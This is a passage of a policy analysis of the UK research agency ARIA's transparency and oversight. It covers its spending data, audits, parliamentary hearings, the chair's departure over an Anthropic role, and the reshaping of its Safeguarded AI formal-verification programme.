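Before ARIA chooses any projects for a programme, it publishes a "programme thesis", in which the programme director explains what the programme is for and why it might work, and invites comments. The revised thesis on climate cooling begins with a list of changes, including more detail on how ARIA would approve outdoor experiments and a new section on why it was leading the research (ARIA, 2024). Outsiders can object before ARIA has committed any money, which people who have to request documents afterwards often cannot do.

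The quarterly data are also fairly detailed. According to *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), ARIA signed 42 contracts and grants of more than £25,000 between April and June 2026, worth about £82 million in total. ARIA gives the recipient, value and length of each, and whether there was a competition. Thirty-four followed a competition, and the six that ARIA awarded directly were worth only about £1 million in total.

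ARIA also lists amendments that increase an agreement's value by more than half. For example, it raised a contract with the company Hash from £0.8 million to £6.5 million, and one with Galois from £177,000 to £3.4 million. The list partly replaces the notices that procurement law would have required.

| Information | Does ARIA publish it? |
|---|---|
| Programme theses | Yes, before it selects projects |
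| Funding recipients and amounts | Yes, every quarter, for awards over £25,000; it removes the names of individuals |
| Payments | Yes, every quarter, for invoices over £25,000 |
| Funding by region | Yes, although the quarterly chart leaves out activation partners |
| Annual report and accounts | Yes |
| Outside interests of board members and programme directors | Partly; it withholds personal shareholdings and the interests of people connected to them |
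| Board minutes | Apparently not, although the annual report lists topics and attendance |
| Rejected bids | No, although it sometimes gives the number of applications |
| Reviewers' advice on bids | Apparently not |
| Correspondence | Not routinely; some has come out through EIR requests |

Some of these gaps are easy to defend, because the FOI Act's exemptions would probably protect most of what is in rejected bids and some reviewers' comments.

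Withholding all the board minutes is harder to justify, because they record decisions about public money. The NAO's auditors read them, but the web page where ARIA set out its reports, data and policies in April 2025 did not include them. The annual report shows that the board met four times in 2025–26 and discussed budgets and new programmes, among other things. It does not show what the board decided about them or whether anyone disagreed.

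Publishing spending data, as ARIA does, is normal for a public funder. UKRI publishes its total spending and its payment-card spending every month, according to its *Financial (transparency) data*, and it also has to answer freedom-of-information requests.

### Why a right to ask would add something

When a body publishes voluntarily, it decides which facts to include and how to label them. In its quarterly list, ARIA describes nearly every research award as "Research and Development", so readers have to look elsewhere to learn what each project is. It gives no reasons for its direct awards. For the Hash contract, it says that the scope was extended but not what the extra £5.7 million will pay for.

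The activation partners are especially hard to trace. ARIA labelled its payments to three of the eight partners it funds "Activation Partner" and its payments to the other five "Research Project". Anyone who searched for the first label would find £1.3 million for the quarter and miss £5.8 million, some of which may have paid for separate research. The regional chart leaves out the partners, whose nationality Drayson had asked about.

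The data also contain mistakes. ARIA gives the value of one Oxford grant as "£4,421,2940", which could mean £4.4 million or, much less plausibly, £44.2 million. Its staff categories add up to 92, but it gives the total as 94. These are minor mistakes, and anyone can email ARIA to ask about them, but it has no duty to reply.

More importantly, ARIA did not name any project it had stopped, or say how many there were, in its 2025–26 annual report. Yet it defends its unusual freedom partly by saying that it stops projects that aren't working and moves the money elsewhere. In the report, ARIA said that it had changed direction in some areas and gave plenty of examples of success, such as an Arctic research team that got a battery prototype ready in three months.

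ARIA has published some unflattering results. It set itself diversity targets for the early stage of its eight new programmes, and reported that five of them missed the target for geographical diversity and two missed the one for gender.

If the FOI Act applied to ARIA, anyone could ask how many projects it had stopped and why, and ARIA would have to answer or justify its refusal. As things stand, a reader can't tell whether ARIA has stopped no projects, doesn't count the ones it stops, or has chosen not to publish the number.

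Proactive publication still has advantages over requests. It reaches everyone at once, lets people compare one quarter with the next, and helps those who don't yet know what to ask. Few people would have thought to request the Hash contract if ARIA had not published the increase. But readers who see the increase have no legal right to be told what ARIA expects to get for the money.

### The climate-cooling programme

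ARIA has been most open about Exploring Climate Cooling, a £56.8 million programme that funds 22 teams to study whether people could ever cool the planet safely, such as by reflecting sunlight or thickening Arctic ice. The project descriptions on ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* page link to full grant agreements, including objectives and milestones. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, every team has also signed a binding pledge to make its experimental data public and let researchers use its patents for free.

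ARIA plans to fund outdoor experiments in five of the projects, and these get the closest scrutiny. An independent committee of eight experts in fields such as climate science, law and ethics examines the plans and advises ARIA's chief executive, who makes the final decision. ARIA promises to publish the committee's letter and the reply before any experiment begins, and to explain any departure from the advice. The committee cannot stop an experiment, but its members can criticise ARIA publicly.

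The committee used to have slightly more power. Under ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025), it could refuse an experiment the first time a team applied. ARIA's leadership could overrule the committee only after the team had revised its plans and applied again. By August 2026 ARIA's website described the committee as making recommendations at both stages, so this temporary veto seems to have gone. But ARIA became more open about the committee's views. The 2025 terms had promised only a summary of them, which the members would write "in consultation with the programme director".

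ARIA appoints the committee's members and in 2024 set their pay at £575 a day, for about one day a month. The pay does not depend on what they recommend. ARIA has published their conflicts of interest. For example, the co-chair Piers Forster works at the University of Leeds, which receives money from the programme, although he took no part in its proposals or in the funding decisions. Readers need to know this to judge how independent the members are, though none of it makes them spokespeople for ARIA.

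The first experiments to go through the process were proposed by Real Ice and Arctic Reflections, which wanted to test ways of thickening sea ice near the Inuit communities of Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq in northern Canada. In a letter of 9 December, the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding them if ARIA confirmed that the plans complied with the law and respected Indigenous rights, and if the teams kept working with local people. It also urged ARIA to seek the consent of two larger Inuit organisations, because the tests could be a first step towards something much bigger. It suggested that ARIA could consider a delay if that consent had not come by the start date.

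Ilan Gur, then chief executive, approved the funding nine days later in ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025). On the law, he required an independent assessment instead of ARIA's own confirmation, which was more than the committee had asked for. He did less than it had asked on consent. He was satisfied that the two local communities had agreed, and he told his staff to do their best to consult the larger organisations before the start, but he treated those organisations' consent as something to build "over time" and did not take up the idea of a delay. Readers can compare the two letters and judge his decision for themselves.

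The committee reviewed 15 documents, most of them from the two groups, and talked to the teams. It did not check whether the plans were legal, which was outside its role. It wrote that it trusted the information to be "complete and true with no substantive omissions", so, like the public, it relied partly on what other people had chosen to show it. But it listed all 15 documents by name, and anyone can now use the EIR to ask for them.

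The committee's freedom to speak has not been tested much. In *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025), it congratulated the teams that ARIA had funded and said that geoengineering "should be debated". It does not seem to have publicly opposed an ARIA decision so far.

Ministers could fairly cite this programme as proof that ARIA can be open without the FOI Act, but it is a poor guide to the agency as a whole. People have the clearest right to demand information about this programme, because the EIR apply to it. That right can't fully explain ARIA's openness, since ARIA set up the committee in 2024, before nearly all of the EIR requests arrived, but the controversy over geoengineering gave it another strong reason to be open. Most of ARIA's programmes are not as controversial, and people don't have the same legal right to information about them. The research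 area that includes climate cooling also accounted for less than 7% of ARIA's research spending in 2025–26.

### The ETC Group's attack

The ETC Group, a small campaigning research collective that opposes geoengineering, argues that ARIA is not open enough about its work in that field. The group's long attack on the agency, *ARIA: The UK's Dubious 'Deeptech' Agency* (March 2026), accuses ARIA of being determined to "cast aside both transparency and the precautionary principle". It also argues that ARIA is using British public money to win favour with American technology investors.

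The charge that ARIA has abandoned transparency is too broad, even though ARIA is outside the FOI Act. At least in the programme that worries the ETC Group most, ARIA publishes its grant agreements and its advisers' reservations.

Its claim that ARIA is defying international moratoria on geoengineering is also disputable. The best-known moratorium, a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, is not legally binding and makes an exception for small-scale scientific studies in controlled settings. People can reasonably disagree about whether an outdoor test counts as such a study.

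The ETC Group's complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger. It argues that ARIA appointed senior people with extensive business interests and did not expect them to give these up. Outsiders can't tell how serious the problem is without knowing these people's personal shareholdings. Even if the FOI Act applied to ARIA, it might not require disclosure, because it has an exemption for personal data. ARIA could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the shareholdings.

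ARIA's accounts put Gur's salary and allowances for 2024–25 at between £385,000 and £390,000, not the £455,000 that the ETC Group gave as his salary. His total pay came to at least £455,000 only with performance pay and pension contributions. The ETC Group was still entitled to say that this is a lot for a public servant.

### What the yearly audit certifies

The head of the NAO, the Comptroller and Auditor General, gives two main opinions on ARIA's accounts each year. The first is on whether the accounts give a true and fair view of ARIA's finances. The second is on "regularity", meaning whether ARIA spent its money on what Parliament intended and followed the rules that apply to it.

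Gareth Davies, who holds the post, gave a clean opinion on both for 2025–26. He signed the certificate on 8 July 2026 and wrote that he had "no observations to make". The audit cost £70,000.

Davies's staff questioned managers, tested individual accounting entries, and read internal audit reports and board minutes. They looked hardest where fraud seemed most likely, including at possible bias in managers' estimates. Estimates matter at ARIA because it usually pays researchers after they have done the work. At the end of March 2026, it calculated that it owed them £28.7 million, equal to 22% of the year's research spending. Where it had no verified claims, ARIA based the figure partly on how earlier projects had progressed.

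ARIA reported no confirmed fraud. It investigated one suspected case, which turned out to be an error. It also recorded £20,492 of "fruitless payments", the Treasury's term for unavoidable payments that bring no benefit.

But a clean opinion on regularity means less at ARIA than it would elsewhere, because fewer rules apply. The main laws and rules Davies said he had considered were the ARIA Act, the Treasury's guidance on managing public money, and the laws on employment, pensions and tax. He did not list procurement law. If ARIA gave a contract to a favoured supplier without a competition, the auditors could not object that it had broken procurement law, though they might still object on other grounds, such as fraud or a breach of the Treasury's guidance.

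In principle, ARIA's accounts could deserve a clean audit opinion even if every project failed, because Parliament allowed ARIA to take a high risk of failure. The opinion does not cover the descriptions of scientific achievements in ARIA's annual report. The auditors read these mainly to check whether they contradict the accounts or what the auditors learned during the audit.

### Where the money went

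The audited accounts give the clearest picture of ARIA's growth.

| £ million | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing for AI | 6.5 | 23.1 |
| Activation partners | 3.3 | 17.7 |
| Scoping Our Planet | 1.2 | 17.5 |
| Robotics | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| Brain technology | 1.7 | 15.1 |
| Mathematics for safe AI | 2.3 | 14.6 |
| Programmable plants | 0 | 12.5 |
| Climate research, including climate cooling | 0 | 8.7 |
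| Other research | less than 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Staff and running costs | 14.2 | 23.8 |
| **Total** | **30.7** | **152.3** |

ARIA's running costs fell from 46% of its spending to 16%, mainly because its first large research programmes were under way. At the end of March 2026, ARIA had committed to pay a further £370.4 million under its research agreements, £202.9 million of it within a year.

ARIA spent £31.7 million less than Parliament allowed, a shortfall of 17%. It says it does not try to spend up to the limit, and that being free to stop or expand projects during the year helps it get value for money. That is a sensible policy for an agency of this kind, and its spending was close to the £150 million it had forecast in January. But a shortfall can also come from projects that start late, and the accounts do not show how much came from each cause.

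The accounts also help in judging the argument that information requests would burden ARIA. Even on a pessimistic estimate, the FOI Act would require about three more staff. At ARIA's average salary of about £104,000, they would cost roughly £310,000 a year before pensions and tax. That is about a tenth of the £2.9 million ARIA spent on communications and engagement, including events and workshops, in 2025–26. ARIA may well need to spend that much on communications, but it can't easily argue that it couldn't afford to answer information requests.

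### The study that the NAO has not done

Unlike the yearly audit, a value-for-money study by the NAO would examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness of ARIA's spending. That means, roughly, whether ARIA paid too much, whether it got enough for the money, and whether it achieved its aims. Auditors could use ARIA's internal records to find out how many projects it had stopped, and how quickly. They could check whether the increases were justified when contracts grew to many times their original value. They could also test ARIA's claims about its activation partners.

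The NAO does not appear to have published such a study of ARIA, or objected to its exclusion from the FOI Act or procurement law. Davies did not mention either exclusion in his 2026 certificate. Lord Morse, his predecessor, had already left the NAO when he voted against the FOI exclusion in 2021.

This silence does not imply approval, since an auditor certifying accounts has no particular reason to discuss laws that don't apply to the body. Even in a value-for-money study, the National Audit Act 1983 does not let the NAO question the merits of policy objectives. The NAO could report waste caused by ARIA's secrecy if it found any, but whether the public should have a right to request information is for Parliament to decide.

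The lack of a study is defensible for now, because ARIA spent very little until 2025 and most of its large projects are still running. A study now could examine how ARIA chooses and manages projects, but not most of their results. The case for a study will get stronger as ARIA's budget grows. The ETC Group reported that the budget was due to rise from £220 million a year to £400 million by 2029–30.

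Even then, the NAO would choose the questions and publish its findings, but not the papers behind them. The FOI Act covers the NAO, so someone could ask the NAO for documents it had obtained from ARIA. But the Act exempts information whose release would harm an auditor's work, and the NAO would probably use that exemption.

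## How Parliament and ministers have scrutinised ARIA in practice

Select committees can call in ARIA's leaders and ask them almost anything, without waiting for the NAO to study the agency. Ministers gave this as one reason in 2021 why ARIA did not need to be subject to the FOI Act. ARIA's leaders have appeared before at least four committee hearings since November 2024, two in each House. In September 2026 the agency's chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at the AI company Anthropic and resigned from ARIA within a week of announcing it, after MPs and the press objected. The hearings and the letters about his resignation are the best evidence of how well these checks work.

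### Who checks a programme

The first of the four hearings took place on 12 November 2024, when ARIA was nearly two years old. Baroness Willis of Summertown, a professor of biodiversity science, asked who had confirmed that ARIA's chosen fields were promising: "Who then kicks the tyres?" (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, 2024).

Ilan Gur, then chief executive, said that programme directors consult researchers, publish their ideas and revise them, and that each programme goes through "a rigorous internal review and approval process" before ARIA commits any money. He gave four criteria: a programme must be transformative if it succeeds, it must differ from what others already fund, its target must be clear to applicants, and its director must have thought about regulation and ethics.

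Those are sensible criteria, but ARIA applies them itself. Gur told MPs the following year that he approved every major funding decision, and Clifford said the board stays out of individual programmes and projects. So the answer to Willis was that outsiders can comment, but ARIA doesn't need their agreement. Parliament wanted ARIA to have this freedom. Gur defended it by saying that committees tend to settle on choices nobody objects to, which is a reasonable worry for an agency meant to take risks.

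Baroness Brown of Cambridge, who chaired the Lords committee, asked whether ARIA, which aims to make AI hardware 1,000 times cheaper, would stop a project that could only make it 100 times cheaper. Gur said ARIA would probably stop or redirect the project. But Clifford then said that, apart from clear dead ends, ARIA would probably not know whether the improvement was ten, 100 or 1,000 times while it was still funding the work. He also said he would be comfortable if all but one of the early programmes missed their objectives.

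The answer was candid and consistent with the ARIA Act, but it makes Parliament's job harder. If results take longer to appear than the funding lasts, a committee can't use them to tell a slow programme from a bad one. It has to judge how ARIA makes decisions instead, and most of the evidence for that is in ARIA's internal papers.

MPs got a little of that evidence on 3 September 2025 through a single question from Allison Gardner, a Labour MP. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), Gur replied that programme directors review their projects every quarter and rate them red, amber or green. The director of the programme on cheaper AI computing had concluded within six months that two of his projects "aren't what we thought they were", and ARIA was shutting them down. Nobody then asked which projects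 they were or how much ARIA had spent on them. ARIA disclosed less in its 2025–26 annual report, which neither named any stopped projects nor gave their number.

Gardner believed that ARIA had been forced to close a geoengineering project. Gur did not correct her at the time, but ARIA later added a note to the transcript saying that no projects in its climate-cooling programme had closed.

### One business case for everything

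Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP and former policing minister, asked 12 questions about how ARIA gets its money. A public body normally has to justify each large piece of spending in a business case, which its department or the Treasury must approve. ARIA has a single business case, which the government has already approved. Gur said it would be almost impossible to ask permission for each programme, because the plans keep changing.

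ARIA draws money from its sponsoring department as it needs it, like other public bodies. Malthouse pointed out that officials often use such requests to ask detailed questions, as the Home Office does when the Metropolitan Police needs funds. Clifford said this does not happen with ARIA, which explains what the money is for but does not go through a separate approval process at that stage. Gur called the exchange "a finance-to-finance conversation", with no discussion of the programmes.

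Malthouse summarised ARIA's funding arrangement by saying, "The bung is a bung is a bung; it comes without questions." That was slightly unfair, because the Treasury had negotiated the arrangement with ARIA at length and, according to Gur, had examined ARIA's budget intensively during the spending review. Gur and the chief finance officer also met a senior official at the department every month or two. But once the government has set the budget, the department exercises very little control over how ARIA spends it. Malthouse said the Treasury had been looking for savings everywhere the year before, but neither witness could recall the department asking ARIA for any.

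There is a good case for this arrangement, because a director would have little freedom to choose projects if an official could block a programme whenever ARIA needed cash. But this argument, like Lord Vallance's warning about a short leash, is about officials, not people who ask for documents.

It also weakens one of the arguments ministers made for the exclusion. Lord Callanan told peers in 2021 that people could send information requests to the departments that dealt with ARIA. But if the department never asks why ARIA chose a project, it probably has no document that explains the choice. ARIA's freedom from ministers therefore limits what the public can learn through these requests.

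### The missing rule on leaving staff

ARIA's programme directors serve for three to five years and then need another job, quite possibly in the field they have been funding. Malthouse asked what would stop a director from joining an organisation they had funded.

Gur said that directors could not fund anything in which they might seem to have a financial interest. He also described a planned policy on departures, under which a director who started talking to a possible employer would have to tell ARIA immediately and take no further part in decisions about that organisation. When Malthouse pressed him on whether any restriction currently applied to somebody leaving for an organisation that had received £10 million, Gur replied, "There is a policy in development."

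By then ARIA had existed for more than two and a half years and had committed about £450 million. Gur's excuse was that no programme director had left and that he did not expect any to leave for at least another 18 months, though he accepted that some might leave earlier. He planned to take the policy to a board meeting about four weeks later, but did not know whether the board would approve it.

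It is unclear whether the board did. No MP asked ARIA to send the committee the finished policy, and ARIA does not appear to publish its board minutes. The answer will matter more from about March 2027, when Gur's 18 months end.

The rule Gur described would also have been fairly mild. It would have covered a director who was already negotiating for a job, but not one who funded a company in the hope of a later offer. A compulsory waiting period would do more to discourage that, but it would make a short-term post at ARIA less attractive. Clifford might not have welcomed one, since he complained at the same hearing that notice periods and gardening leave (paid time away from work before someone can join a new employer) had slowed ARIA down more than anything else.

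Malthouse found a real gap in ARIA's rules with a few minutes of questions, apparently drawing on general experience of government, without a leak or a newspaper story. This is probably the best example of the committee system working as ministers had promised. But it depended on an MP thinking of the question, and the committee had not questioned ARIA before.

### Clifford's defence of the exclusion

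The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, knew the argument over freedom of information well, having led for Labour when MPs examined the ARIA Bill in 2021. At one session that April, she complained that Dominic Cummings, whom she called the architect of the agency, had apparently refused to give evidence (Hansard, 2021).

In 2025 she raised the subject near the end of the hearing, shortly after telling members they could leave for Prime Minister's Questions. She noted that DARPA is subject to freedom-of-information law and asked the witnesses for their view.

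Clifford said that being exempt from the FOI Act was very different from wanting secrecy. He thought ARIA had taken "one of the most radically transparent approaches" of any organisation of its type. He also thought that it needed to limit its administrative work because it was small. He believed it would be "a less good equilibrium" if ARIA were subject to the Act but much less transparent than today.

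That is true, but nobody had proposed it. The FOI Act would not require ARIA to stop publishing anything, and Clifford did not explain why it would publish less. Perhaps he meant that the staff who now prepare material for the website would have to answer requests instead. If so, a few extra staff would solve the problem, and UKRI already does both. Clifford also told the committee that "everything is published online on the website", which is wrong because ARIA withholds its board minutes and its directors' personal shareholdings, among other things.

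Onwurah thanked him and moved on to public communication. She did not mention the minutes or shareholdings, or ask what ARIA would publish less of. This may be because her party, now in government, was defending the exclusion it had once opposed, but the lack of time could explain her silence equally well.

### Where the questions came from

About a fifth of the committee's numbered questions that morning concerned general AI policy, such as copyright, because Clifford had recently been the prime minister's adviser on AI. The other Commons hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Committee oral evidence* (2025), was part of a review of several institutions and dealt partly with how ARIA's long-term bets fitted the government's industrial strategy.

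Some of the sharper questions in September 2025 used figures that ARIA or the press had published. Steve Race, a Labour MP, pointed out that more than half of ARIA's funding went to London and the south-east. Gardner asked why the West Midlands received only 0.8%, and Gur replied only that ARIA should look into it. A year later his successor, Kathleen Fisher, admitted to the Lords committee that "we are not where we want to be" on regional funding, Times Higher Education reported. Proactive publication let politicians in both Houses raise the same problem.

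Onwurah also asked about a point made in Research Professional News, that ARIA had spent only £16.5 million on research in its first two years. Gur replied that its programmes ran for three to five years, so the money would go out gradually. ARIA's accounts have since largely supported his explanation, with spending up fivefold in 2025–26.

No MP quoted an internal ARIA document, such as a programme review or a reviewer's warning about a project. The committee can call for such papers. Without them, members had to rely on what the two witnesses chose to tell them, and both had an interest in presenting ARIA well. The hearing was friendly, and Onwurah called it "inspiring".

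She ended by asking how Parliament could best scrutinise ARIA. She quoted Lord Vallance's advice, given as outgoing chief scientific adviser before he became a minister, to question the chair if necessary but "leave the CEO alone". Gur thought that occasional hearings were important, but that frequent ones would "probably just be boring" because research takes so long. He had a point about the science, but the rule on leaving staff did not depend on any scientific result, and a short follow-up letter would have been enough to check on it.

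### The chair's job at Anthropic

Ministers appointed Clifford as ARIA's first chair in July 2022. The dates of his departure come mostly from McDonald (2026), the science minister's letter to Onwurah.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic |
| August | They agreed safeguards that would let him stay as ARIA's chair |
| 2 September | Clifford's new job became public |
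| 4 September | Onwurah wrote to the government about a "clear conflict of interest" |
| 6 September | Clifford decided to resign |
| 7 September | He announced his resignation |
| 8 September | The Lords committee questioned Fisher |
| 18 September | Chris McDonald, the science minister, replied to Onwurah |
| 6 November | End of the transition period during which Clifford had agreed to stay |

Clifford was to be Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* described the job as full-time. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, reported that Anthropic had said the job would not conflict with his work at ARIA.

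Onwurah disagreed. Writing to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called it a "global lobbying role" and pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds is related to AI or uses it. She asked four questions:

- How had the government made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence?
- What assessment of the conflict had it carried out before agreeing that Clifford could stay?
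- What would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information, intentionally or not?
- Could a conflict ever be too serious to manage by keeping the person out of certain decisions?

ARIA's chair can learn about research plans early and has good access to ministers, and both would be valuable to Clifford's new employer, where his job was to deal with governments. There was probably little danger of his steering a grant to the company, because ARIA's board does not choose projects. The single business case also made his independence more important. The department leaves ARIA's programmes alone and relies on the board to make sure the agency runs properly, so a conflict of interest at the head of the board affects one of the few checks on ARIA's decisions.

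Nobody appears to have shown that Clifford misused his position. He said he was resigning so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work. According to Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan thought the same facts could support both versions.

The timing suggests that publicity was decisive. Officials knew about the job for 33 days before it became public, and concluded that Clifford could do both. The arrangement ended four days after the news broke, though no important new fact about the conflict seems to have emerged in that time. The Stack's report of the appointment already included an MP's objection.

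Parliament therefore reacted quickly, but it did not discover the conflict itself and learned of the appointment only when the public did. If Clifford had taken a less prominent job, or if the press had been less interested in ARIA, the safeguards might have stayed in place for years.

The Lords hearing with Fisher, at which Lord Drayson raised the American partners, happened to fall the day after Clifford announced his resignation. Fisher told peers that she understood the concern, but that "Aria did not have a role in that decision", Times Higher Education reported. She also thought it essential that the chair have no conflict that got in the agency's way. Her answer was fair, because ministers appoint the chair and their officials had assessed the conflict, but it meant that the only witness could not explain what had gone wrong.

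### What the minister's letter left out

Onwurah said Clifford had made the right decision but that "important questions remain" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). McDonald replied on the day of her deadline.

He said that officials had applied the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and had agreed the safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. The safeguards required Clifford to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and not to let the company gain from information he had acquired at ARIA.

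McDonald then listed further safeguards for the two months that Clifford would remain. ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnership. Clifford could not use his position to help Anthropic raise money or improve its public profile, and he had to tell the department if the company took a public position that might conflict with his duties as chair. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of the safeguards. McDonald described the August safeguards only in outline, so it is hard to tell how much stricter the new ones were.

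The letter answered Onwurah's questions about safeguards and information reasonably well. It described how officials had assessed the conflict, but not what they had concluded about each risk or why they thought the risks manageable. It did not answer her last question, about when a conflict is too serious for safeguards to manage. That answer would have been the most useful of the four for future cases, and Clifford's resignation had just given the government a good example to discuss.

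McDonald also did not say whether any minister knew about the arrangement in August, or mention Clifford's term of office. Clifford wrote that he had completed his first full term that month, so the government presumably extended or renewed his appointment at about the time officials were assessing the conflict. It would be useful to know whether the person who approved the new term had been told about Anthropic.

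The government has been more open about a comparable appointment. When the former prime minister Rishi Sunak wanted to become a paid adviser to Anthropic, ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs, considered the risks and published its advice in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). Different rules applied to Sunak, who had already left ministerial office. But Clifford planned to hold both jobs at once, which gave the public more reason to see the assessment.

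McDonald did ask his officials to look for ways to strengthen how the new department handles conflicts. No successor to Clifford appears to have been announced. In early November, the Lords committee had no further hearing scheduled. It is unclear whether Onwurah's committee has pursued the question McDonald left unanswered.

### What a request to the department could reach

The Clifford case is a fairly weak argument for bringing ARIA under the FOI Act, because the sponsoring department assessed the conflict and the Act already covers that department. Anyone can ask the department for the August assessment. It might rely on the exemptions for personal data or frank advice, but it would have to justify doing so.

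A request would also have been too slow to affect the outcome. If a reporter had sent one on 2 September, the normal deadline for a reply would have been 30 September, more than three weeks after Clifford resigned. Before 2 September, hardly anyone outside the government, ARIA and Anthropic would have known there was anything to ask about. Publishing the safeguards when officials agreed them would have done more good than a right to request them.

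The position is different for ARIA's own decisions. The table gives the probable position for the main records raised in the hearings and letters. It leaves aside any environmental information, which people can request from ARIA directly.

| Record | Who probably holds it | Could an FOI request to the department reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| The August assessment of Clifford's conflict | The department | Yes, subject to exemptions |
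| ARIA's fortnightly reports on the safeguards | Both | Yes, subject to exemptions |
| The single business case | Both | Yes, subject to exemptions |
| ARIA's requests to draw down money | Both | Yes, but they may say little about programmes |
| Notes of meetings between ARIA and officials | The department, if anyone took notes | Yes, subject to exemptions |
| Internal reviews of proposed programmes | ARIA | Only if ARIA sent copies |
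| Project ratings and reasons for stopping projects | ARIA | Only if ARIA sent copies |
| Board papers on the rule for leaving staff | ARIA | Only if ARIA sent copies |
| Programme directors' declarations about future jobs | ARIA | Only if ARIA sent copies |
| ARIA's own correspondence with Anthropic | ARIA | Only if somebody copied in officials |

The FOI Act covers information that the department holds, but does not oblige it to collect more from ARIA. Ministers can demand papers from ARIA under section 6 of the ARIA Act, and once the department has a copy, the public can request it. For example, McDonald's department wanted to know how ARIA was handling the conflict, and through the fortnightly reports it now probably holds records that would otherwise have stayed inside the agency. It has much less reason to ask for papers on an ordinary programme, because it does not approve ARIA's programmes.

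If a programme director left to join a company they had funded, ARIA would hold almost all the important records. A reporter could find the award in ARIA's quarterly data and the new job on the director's LinkedIn page, but would have no right to find out when the director told ARIA about the job, or whether the director approved any payments to the company after that.

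## Transparency and insulation in ARIA's AI safety programme

The EIR give access to little information about Safeguarded AI, a programme that matters a lot to both sides of the argument over the exclusion. Some of its results could help criminals attack computer systems, which is a good reason for secrecy. But the programme is supposed to give people grounds for trusting AI, and ARIA has close links with companies that build AI, which are both reasons for openness.

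### What the programme does now

The Safeguarded AI programme funds research on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a written specification. Unlike ordinary testing, which covers only some of the situations a system might face, a proof covers all those in the specification. But proofs can take a lot of labour. ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026) notes that verifying seL4, an operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years.

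ARIA hopes that AI agents can now do most of that work. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a small separate program can check a finished proof however they found it. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, describes a plan to build open-source tools for this and try them on important systems, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann took over as programme director in 2026 from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who designed the programme and now advises it.

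The programme has a budget of £59 million and ends in late 2027. In June 2026, ARIA's website showed that the agency had funded 22 teams to work on the underlying theory and six more to study social, legal and governance questions. By September, the site's *Funded projects* page marked at least seven of the theory projects as "closed", which could mean that a team had finished or that ARIA had stopped its project.

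The newest part is a £20 million cybersecurity competition. Three to six "blue teams" will build software and prove that it is secure, and a "red team" will try to break it. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for attacks and one for choosing the next target. ARIA planned to start on 1 September 2026, but in December it still promised on its *Safeguarded AI* page to name the winners "in the coming months".

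### Dropping the £18 million strand

The programme's original plan, set out in Dalrymple's thesis of early 2024, was to put powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper" that would hold it to mathematical safety guarantees. Dalrymple hoped to build a consensus that nobody should deploy such AI in any other way. To develop the AI for this, ARIA (2025) offered a grant of £18 million to a single organisation. It paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, then opened the final round to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

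ARIA cancelled the competition without choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations, so he thought general-purpose models would soon do what the grant would have paid for. He told Ammann and Ant Rowstron, then ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would probably pick none of the applicants. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could stop it. On a call, the chief executive agreed, and the money went to the toolkit instead.

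In 2026 ARIA also called off a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. It said progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", but that it might extend a few first-round projects that had done exceptionally well. Hash, the company whose contract grew sharply, leads a Safeguarded AI project on pharmaceutical supply chains, so an extension may explain the increase, for which ARIA gave no reason in its quarterly list.

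ARIA explained these decisions fairly well, and much more fully than in its annual report, where it told Parliament about "pivoting elements of our Safeguarded AI programme". The forecast behind the first decision looks sound. Bursuc and colleagues, whose 2025 benchmark ARIA cites, found that general-purpose models could already write verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one formal language, though only 27% in another, and models have improved a lot since then.

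In the interview, Dalrymple did not say how many organisations had applied, whether outside reviewers had read their bids, or what the preparatory work had cost. Ammann later wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It is unclear whether this political judgement had already influenced the decision to cancel the grant.

### Reasons to leave ARIA alone

The cancellation of an £18 million grant competition around the time of its deadline is a good example of the kind of decision ARIA's defenders want to protect. It looks bad, but it probably saved money. A director who expected a rejected bidder or a journalist to read his emails might have let the competition run and funded a mediocre team. Philip Bond made this argument in general terms in 2021.

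On the other hand, ARIA itself published the story less than two months after the deadline, including the fact that Dalrymple had not thought of stopping, and nothing terrible seems to have followed. An agency willing to publish that conversation can't be very afraid of embarrassment. But ARIA chose the timing and wording, and it is easier to be candid about a decision that turned out well than about a half-formed doubt.

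Political pressure is a more specific worry for this programme than for most. The programme originally aimed to persuade the world to restrict how companies deploy powerful AI, and both supporters and opponents of such restrictions could use information requests to look for material that helps their case. But the exclusion doesn't protect the programme from pressure by ministers. And if somebody accuses ARIA of serving the AI companies, the exclusion means no independent regulator can examine the relevant correspondence and clear ARIA.

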